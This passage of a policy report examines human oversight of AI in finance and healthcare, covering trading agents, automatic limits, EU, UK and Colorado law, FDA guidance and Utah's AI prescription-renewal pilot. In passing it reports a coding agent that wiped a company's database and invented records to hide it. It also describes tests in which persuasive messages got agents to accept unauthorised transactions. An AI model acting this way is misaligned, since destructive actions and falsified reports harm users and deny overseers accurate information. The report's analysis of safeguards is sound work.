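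Other kinds of AI can fail in opposite ways. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Withdrawing makes sense if an investor expects many others to do so. When the fund could default, Q-learning investors withdrew too often, even from sound funds, because they learned to avoid staying after a rare bad outcome. Much the same flaw made Dou's traders too cautious, but here it could cause a run. The default risk did not have this effect on LLM investors. But when the right choice depended on what others would do, identical LLMs with identical instructions formed different expectations, which made the number of withdrawals unpredictable.

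Markets of LLM agents may also work less well in ordinary trading. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), they settled on the competitive price less reliably than human markets did.

There is very little evidence from live markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on LLM trading agents and found that nearly all the work on systemic risk used simulations. Some live evidence comes from Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money. Most of the models lost money over a short season, and their stated confidence did not track their results. But six accounts are far too few to show what would happen if agents managed a large share of a market.

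### What banks' agents do now

As the Bank of England's survey showed, few UK financial firms let agents make trades or payments. More commonly, agents do part of a process. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Adam Mills, 2026) describes this arrangement in *Newsweek*, based on an interview with Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers. An agent reads the documents in an insurance claim and compares them with the customer's policy. The insurer's fixed rules then decide routine claims, and unusual ones go to a person. Banks similarly automate parts of underwriting and the checks on new customers. This is a supplier's account, so it probably describes the more orderly deployments.

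There is little public record of losses caused by banks' own agents. Damle (2025) warns in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, published in the American Bankers Association's magazine, that a financial agent's mistake could set off millions of dollars in erroneous trades. But his examples of actual harm come from outside banking, such as a coding agent that reportedly wiped a software company's database and then invented records to hide it. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, but does not connect the mistake to a bank.

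The thin record is weak evidence that such losses are rare. A bank has little reason to publicise an error that it can absorb or quietly refund, and staff may log it as an ordinary processing fault. The record could also be thin because agents are still little used, in which case it is little help in predicting what will happen when they handle more payments.

### Why approval fails at machine speed

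People cannot approve every trade made by a system like Knight's. At five seconds per trade, one person would have needed more than 5,500 hours to review the 4 million trades. Reviewing them within the 45 minutes would have taken about 7,400 people working without a pause. Five seconds would also have been too short for a real check, and reviewers who saw thousands of good trades in a row would be prone to automation bias.

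People can still approve the software's operating limits and decide when it may restart after a fault, but the checks while it is running have to be automatic.

### Limits and automatic stops

US brokers already have to make such checks. Under the SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, a broker's systems must block orders that are abnormal in price or size, look like duplicates, or would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). A simple comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it could have exposed the fault, because another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were already complete.

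The same limits work on an AI agent, provided they are enforced outside the model. Ren and colleagues describe a test that compared three ways to stop an agent from making unauthorised transactions. An agent that could act directly accepted all 36 unauthorised requests. One with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. In the third design, the agent could only propose a transaction, and separate software with fixed rules checked its authority and issued a single-use permit. That design accepted none of the 36 and let through all 8 legitimate requests. The test was tiny, and its creators present it only as a demonstration of the mechanism, but the result makes sense because a persuasive message can change what an LLM proposes but not a fixed spending limit.

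Developers of trading agents have been slow to adopt the controls that market rules require. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the academic designs it rated implemented them.

Limits restrict the size of a mistake but don't detect mistakes that stay within them. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues review, small changes to an agent's record of its own holdings led it to put far too much money into a few assets, without setting off its risk controls. Comparing the agent's record with the broker's every day, as trading firms already do for human traders, should catch that kind of error.

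One firm's limits cannot prevent a crash that occurs while every firm is within its limits. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share or contract when its price moves too far. The halt interrupts the chain of sales and gives buyers time to appear. Cecchetti and colleagues expect circuit breakers to become more important as AI spreads, but also cite research showing that prices swing more sharply as a halt approaches. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt have a reason to sell before it begins.

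### Staged permissions and reversible transactions

According to Wehmeyer, banks and insurers often let an agent handle a narrow group of simple cases first and add harder ones as it proves accurate. He recommends testing the agent beforehand on past cases with known outcomes, then tracking how often staff correct it. He also warns that a firm can automate a larger share of its decisions while approving more bad loans.

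A good record at one stage doesn't justify much trust at the next. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of up to £200 each without an error. By the rule of thumb used for rare harms in clinical trials, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would put at most £600 at risk in the next 1,000 payments. If the bank then raises the cap to £20,000, the same error rate could cost up to £60,000. Larger payments may also be less routine, so the bank needs fresh evidence before each increase.

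Making an agent's actions reversible restores some of the time people had to catch mistakes before automation. A bank can let an agent prepare a payment immediately but hold the money for an hour, while the customer gets a message and can cancel it. The delay helps only if somebody is likely to look. It doesn't help with trades on an exchange, where another investor has already taken the other side. Knight couldn't cancel the trades that left it with unwanted positions, and its loss came from having to get rid of those positions.

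A drawback of automatic stops is that they also block customers' valid orders. A firm that sets its limits too low will stop often, and its staff may get used to restarting the system without finding out why it stopped. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. A few unnecessary halts are worth accepting in a system that can lose money that fast, but a bank whose agent sorts insurance documents can reasonably let it run while someone investigates.

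## What human oversight does general law require?

Market access rules and circuit breakers apply only to trading. Other laws cover lenders, insurers, hospitals and employers, and deal mainly with decisions about individual people. These laws differ most in how a human reviewer's involvement affects which rules apply. Under some, a company avoids most of the rules by including a reviewer, so it has a reason to add one whether or not the reviewer catches errors.

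### Decisions made solely by machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

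The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for health data and other sensitive information.

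A lender that relies on the contract exception must therefore have a person review a refusal when the applicant asks, but it doesn't need a person to approve every refusal.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could have a clerk click "approve" on everything. European data protection authorities tried to close it in 2018 guidance, which says that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But to enforce this, a regulator still has to find out what the clerk did.

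### When a credit score is itself a decision

The leading case on Article 22, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

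The CJEU disagreed and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low, and the CJEU considered this enough to show a significant effect on the applicant.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the court treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

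After this judgment, a bank employee's signature on the refusal is no longer decisive. The legal test is how much the bank relied on the score, but the CJEU set no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that the CJEU took the degree of reliance from the German court's description. Suppose two banks each get 1,000 applications with low scores. The first refuses 990, while the second has staff check payslips and refuses 700. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but the second might not. SCHUFA's legal duties would then depend on how its customers use the score, and SCHUFA may not know how they use it.

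The degree of reliance is also a poor measure of how good the review is. A bank could reduce its reliance by letting staff override the score at random, which would probably make its decisions worse.

The judgment allows credit scoring of this kind only under one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left the German court to check whether German law authorised it. The same reasoning might apply to a medical risk score that staff nearly always follow, but the CJEU ruled only on credit.

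### What an explanation must contain

In 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a company must tell people about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how.

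Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say it would have accepted her if she had lived at the same address for two years instead of one. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

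An explanation like this helps a customer correct a wrong address or an old debt. It is less useful against bias, because she can't tell from her own case whether the model treats people like her unfairly. It would still be better than Earnest's drop-down menu of reasons.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from the purpose of a system. If a system's intended use is on a list of high-risk uses, both its provider (usually the company that developed it) and its deployer (the bank or hospital that uses it) have duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duty to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

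- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Before first using a system for credit scoring or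 for pricing life or health insurance, a deployer must also assess its effects on people's rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

These duties address lack of information and lack of authority, two of the ways a reviewer loses control. At most, the word "support" covers lack of time. Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle or requires a deployer to measure how many errors she catches. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for loans or diagnoses. Under that rule, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

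*Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises the awareness duty in particular. Automation bias depends heavily on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it, but the Act places the duty on the provider, who doesn't control a hospital's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a provider could put a warning on the screen and say that it had made users aware. The experiments on trained physicians give little reason to expect such a warning to help much.

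### Which uses are high-risk?

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads it. Medical devices come under the Act by another route. They are high-risk if the AI is the device or a safety component of it and EU law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale.

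| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit for a mortgage or an ordinary loan | Yes |
| Scoring a company's credit | No |
| Setting a loan's interest rate with a separate pricing system | No, according to the draft |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications | No |
| Assessing risk or setting premiums in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Checking health insurance claims | No, according to the draft |
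| Deciding who is eligible for essential public healthcare | Yes |
| Prioritising emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Yes |
| Guiding treatment with a device that an outside body must assess | Yes |

Because the high-risk rules exclude insurance claims, they probably wouldn't apply to a private European insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care, even though the Commission accepts that claims systems can affect people's enjoyment of their insurance. The rules would apply if a public authority used the same tool to cut off healthcare benefits. Share trading isn't on the list of high-risk uses either, so the rules would not cover software like Knight's.

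According to the draft, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a use is high-risk, except as evidence that the system does only minor preparatory work. That exception doesn't apply to credit-scoring systems because they profile people, and the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products such as medical devices. Days before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

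The regulation gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Without a delay, companies would have had to spend money meeting requirements that nobody had yet specified. This is a fair reason to delay Article 14, because without an agreed test, a developer can't easily tell whether people can "effectively" oversee its system.

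The case for the delay is much weaker for deployers, because a hospital doesn't need a technical standard to train its reviewers and give them the authority to say no. The delay also leaves people without these protections for another 16 months while adoption is rising quickly. EU lawmakers could have postponed the design duties and kept the original date for some of the deployers' duties.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act exempts systems already in use on the new dates until their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties, and the model's developer can keep selling the same version to other lenders. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Lenders redesign their models from time to time, and a significant redesign would end the exemption, but the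 rule gives them a reason to postpone one.

The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require trained reviewers for high-risk systems once it applies.

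### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British companies have been able to make significant decisions automatically on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, rather than only under the three exceptions. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

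Companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Little may change in practice for a refused borrower, because lenders could already rely on the contract exception and had to offer much the same safeguards.

The new wording is clearer than the EU's about which decisions count as solely automated. A decision does if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and a company has to consider how far profiling produced the result. A clerk who approves everything would not satisfy that test. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a later government could weaken the requirement without a new Act. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

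### Colorado and the attempts to override it

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so states have written their own. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. It never took effect. The state postponed it to June 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Less than three weeks later, the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

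The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. From 1 January 2027, the new law will cover technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those on loans, insurance and healthcare. When such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can also correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the company has to provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable, and that people can't sue under the law themselves because only the attorney general can enforce it.

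Until 2030, companies will also generally have 60 days to correct a violation before the state acts, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. According to the same report, the attorney general's first draft rules offered both a low and a high threshold for material influence. A high threshold might exclude a score that an underwriter treats as one factor among several.

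Businesses and consumer groups want to change the rules in opposite directions. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that the October draft goes beyond the law and asks for at least a year to comply after the state publishes the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this doesn't bind future enforcement. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules.

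Federal politicians have tried to stop state laws like this one. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

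In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay Colorado's new law. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* (2026) that he still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, along with new Californian rules. It is hard to know how much the federal pressure contributed to Colorado's retreat, since local businesses had also lobbied hard against the 2024 law.

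California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The table compares what a company gains under each law by adding a reviewer.

| Law | When it applies | What adding a reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with serious effects is solely automated | Avoids the rule if her involvement is real, but a score she relies on heavily may still be covered |
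| EU AI Act | The system is intended for a high-risk use | Nothing, because the Act requires oversight anyway |
| UK law | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Avoids the rule if her involvement is meaningful |
| Colorado | The technology materially influences an important decision | Perhaps little, because a recommendation or score can be enough |
| California | The technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Avoids the rule if she can interpret the output, considers it with other information and can change the decision |

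### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight rules protect people only if reviewers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding too many of their own.
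2. Reviewers mostly can't do this. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and bring in their own biases, and training or explanations don't reliably help.
3. The rules therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They nevertheless make flawed algorithms look safe, so governments adopt systems that they would otherwise have to justify or reject. When something goes wrong, they can blame the reviewer.
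5. Governments should therefore stop treating a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to scrutinise that evidence.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. The physicians in the intensive-care simulation would have stopped most of the dangerous doses, and the loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' field experiment improved on their algorithm. But both groups had time and relevant knowledge, and the loan evaluators also had reasons they could check. Green is probably right about reviewers who have none of these.

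Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that its demands for competence, authority and support require institutions to create better conditions. But a deployer can meet those demands on paper without ever gathering the evidence Green wants on whether its reviewers catch errors.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A refused borrower may want someone to hear her side, and she can supply facts that the model lacked, such as a new job. Green's evidence comes mostly from reviewers given the same case as the algorithm, so it is much weaker evidence against review on request, which the GDPR, UK law and Colorado's law provide for in some form. But few people request it, as the Medicare Advantage appeals showed.

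The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, has seen the attitude Green describes, and says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. UnitedHealth defends its use of nH Predict partly by saying that only physicians deny cover. Neither example shows that an institution would have rejected an algorithm without a reviewer to point to. Green wrote about governments, whereas a private lender has its own reason to reject a bad model, because defaults cost it money. That reason is much weaker for an insurer, which saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim.

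The fourth premise applies best to laws that a company can avoid by adding a reviewer, and less well to the AI Act, which also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and test for accuracy, whoever signs the decisions. The Act could accommodate Green's proposal. If the technical standards define "effectively" overseeing a system by how many planted errors reviewers catch, providers who follow them will have to produce much of the evidence he asks for. If the standards require only a warning about automation bias and a stop button, his criticism will also apply to the Act.

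## How have medical regulators responded?

In the United States, a company can keep clinical software outside medical device law if a clinician can check its advice. The FDA requires many devices to have clearance or approval before they are sold, but it can't require this for software that isn't legally a device. Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules applies well to this law, because the clinician's review replaces checks that the FDA might otherwise make.

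### When is clinical software a medical device?

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or treatment guidelines.
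3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. A program that reads X-rays fails the first, so it is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks its results. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third because its users aren't health professionals. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk software.

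Most of the argument is about the third and fourth criteria, which I will call support and review. To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that a company explain in plain language which data the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this criterion because the company doesn't tell doctors which facts from the record the tool uses or which of them most influenced the suggestion.

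A company therefore has to give doctors enough information to check the software, but it doesn't routinely have to show that doctors catch its mistakes. At a public briefing in March, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said the agency may ask about usability testing if it doubts that a product meets the review criterion, but they had no specific recommendations for the tests. They also said that software built on an LLM can meet the criterion if it enables a proper review. CORA, the dermatology assistant, showed physicians the passages behind each answer, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

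### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), interpreted the support criterion strictly. Software failed the criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, produced a risk score for a disease, or supported an urgent decision. The FDA was mainly concerned about automation bias, reasoning that a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

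Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that these conditions went beyond the law and held back useful products, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their legal objection had merit, since the law's four criteria don't mention the number of options or the time available.

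On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for a change of this size. They quote the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation or risk score | Fails the support criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
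| Urgent decisions | Fail both the support and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the support criterion | Discussed under the review criterion |
| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

The exception for single recommendations relies on enforcement discretion, which means a regulator announces that it will not enforce a rule against a class of products. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rule without a new law.

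Lawyers disagreed about how the FDA's update treated automation bias and urgent decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described the FDA as retreating on both. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the update incremental. It found that the FDA had moved automation bias to the review criterion and split urgency between the two criteria.

Cooley's reading fits the text better. The confusion arose partly because the 6 January version still mentioned urgent decisions under the support criterion. An article in the National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance without those words, calling this a minor correction. Its staff confirmed in March that urgency now matters only for the review criterion.

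Moving urgency from one criterion to another makes little difference, because urgent software already failed the review criterion in 2022, and failing one criterion is enough to make it a device. More importantly, the FDA dropped its warning that doctors may be more prone to automation bias when they see a single answer. The new guidance gives no evidence that the warning was wrong, and the only research it cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper.

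The old rule may not have protected patients much, though. The main experiments with planted errors didn't compare a single answer with a list of options, so nobody knows how many mistakes a list would have prevented. The rule also gave companies a reason to add inferior options to avoid regulation.

The new exception is hard to apply. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", and the article in the National Law Review adds that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option qualifies. In practice, the company will usually make that judgment first. If a diagnostic model wrongly rules out every alternative to pneumonia, it will present pneumonia as the only plausible diagnosis, just as software that qualifies for the exception would. Doctors would most need to see the alternatives when the model makes this kind of error.

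### A heart-risk tool under both versions

One of the FDA's examples shows how the two versions differ. A tool estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose it gives a 60-year-old man a 12% risk over the next ten years.

The tool meets the first two criteria under either version, because it uses ordinary medical information and doesn't analyse images or raw signals. If it also shows the doctor its inputs, its method and the results of its validation studies, it meets the review criterion too.

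Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, the tool was a device because a risk score failed the support criterion. The tool still fails that criterion under the 2026 guidance, but the FDA won't enforce device rules against it if a single score is clinically appropriate. The company can then sell the tool without showing the FDA its validation studies, leaving the doctor or hospital to judge them.

Now suppose the tool predicts the man's risk over the next 24 hours. In 2022 it would have failed both the support and review criteria. In 2026 it would still fail the review criterion, because the doctor would have too little time to consider the basis for the score. The exception therefore wouldn't apply, and the FDA would still regulate the tool. FDA staff said in March that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still pass.

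A sepsis alert is a device under both versions of the FDA's guidance, but the agency has changed its position on some cancer software. In 2022 its examples of devices included a program that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to name a specific chemotherapy drug. The FDA has removed that example and now says that a program can use the same information to tell a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which a drug is approved without being a device, provided it meets the review criterion. The two programs do slightly different things, but an oncologist might well treat their outputs the same way.

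### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than the FDA by allowing an AI system to make a treatment decision. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The plan is for the AI eventually to do this without a physician approving each renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind.

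A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules while a company tests an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to another 12. The state agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a prescription renewal. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber on such a renewal but has no contact with the patient, so a prescription could carry the name of a clinician who never considered it.

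A patient tells the AI which prescription she wants to renew. The AI checks her identity and the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The agreement limits renewals to a fixed list of about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list includes psychiatric medicines and birth control. The state bars the AI from renewing controlled substances, such as opioids. Techdatorom's *Utah Becomes First State to Pilot AI for Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes pain treatments, injectable drugs and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

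The AI must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review at any time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely.

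The state plans to reduce physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | What physicians do | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Human in the loop |
| 2 | Review renewals soon after the AI issues them | Human on the loop |
| 3 | Review a random sample | Human on the loop, with most renewals unchecked |

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that physicians were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Even if they found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb used for rare harms in clinical trials. The state should therefore base its decision to move to the next phase on far more than 250 cases.

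### Why 99.2% agreement is weak evidence

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Matt Pavelle, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the study.

The study tested urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care patient has a new complaint, such as a cough or a rash, and the clinician has to work out what is wrong. A patient who wants a renewal usually has a known diagnosis, and the danger is that something has changed since a doctor last saw her. For example, her kidneys may have got worse, or she may have started another drug. An AI could handle new complaints well and still miss such a change.

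The measure of agreement also seems to have been loose. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases and differed in 95 cases. The treatment plans differed in only four cases, so at least 91 patients had different diagnoses but matching plans. This can be reasonable, because many minor infections need only rest and fluids, but agreement on treatment therefore doesn't show that the AI understood the case.

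High agreement would be even easier on renewals, because most requests are probably safe to approve. If 95 in every 100 are safe, a program that approved every request would agree with a careful physician 95% of the time but wrongly approve the five that should have been refused.

### The Medical Licensing Board objects

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, pending further discussion. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

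The state refused the next day. Its officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to review the data with them, but noted that the board's role was only advisory. They also objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

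The reply addresses the concern about patients in the first phase, when a physician approves each renewal, but does much less to address it for the third, when nobody will look at most renewals. The board was presumably worried about that phase too, since it is the purpose of the pilot. The state could have continued the first phase and promised not to start the second until the board had reviewed the results.

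In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Under the FDA's four criteria, a system that renews prescriptions without a clinician's approval looks very much like a medical device, because no health professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect. But AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

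### What the pilot has found so far

In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and rated none above a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

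The state has since published figures on the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. If those rates apply to the renewals it recommended, physicians would at first disagree with about 65 of them, and about 22 would remain in dispute after the second review. In the third phase, most of those 22 would go to the pharmacy without anyone checking them. Some of the disputes would be harmless differences of opinion, but the percentages don't show how many.

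The 91% is well below the 99.2% in Doctronic's study, which is another reason not to apply the study's figure to renewals. Even 91% may overstate agreement if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own. Yesil also warns that agreement shows whether the AI followed the protocol, not whether patients avoided harm over time.

The state could get better evidence by hiding the AI's answer from physicians for some requests and slipping in test cases with known dangers, such as a drug that interacts badly with one the patient has just started. The test cases would show whether the AI catches the danger and, if it doesn't, whether the physician does.

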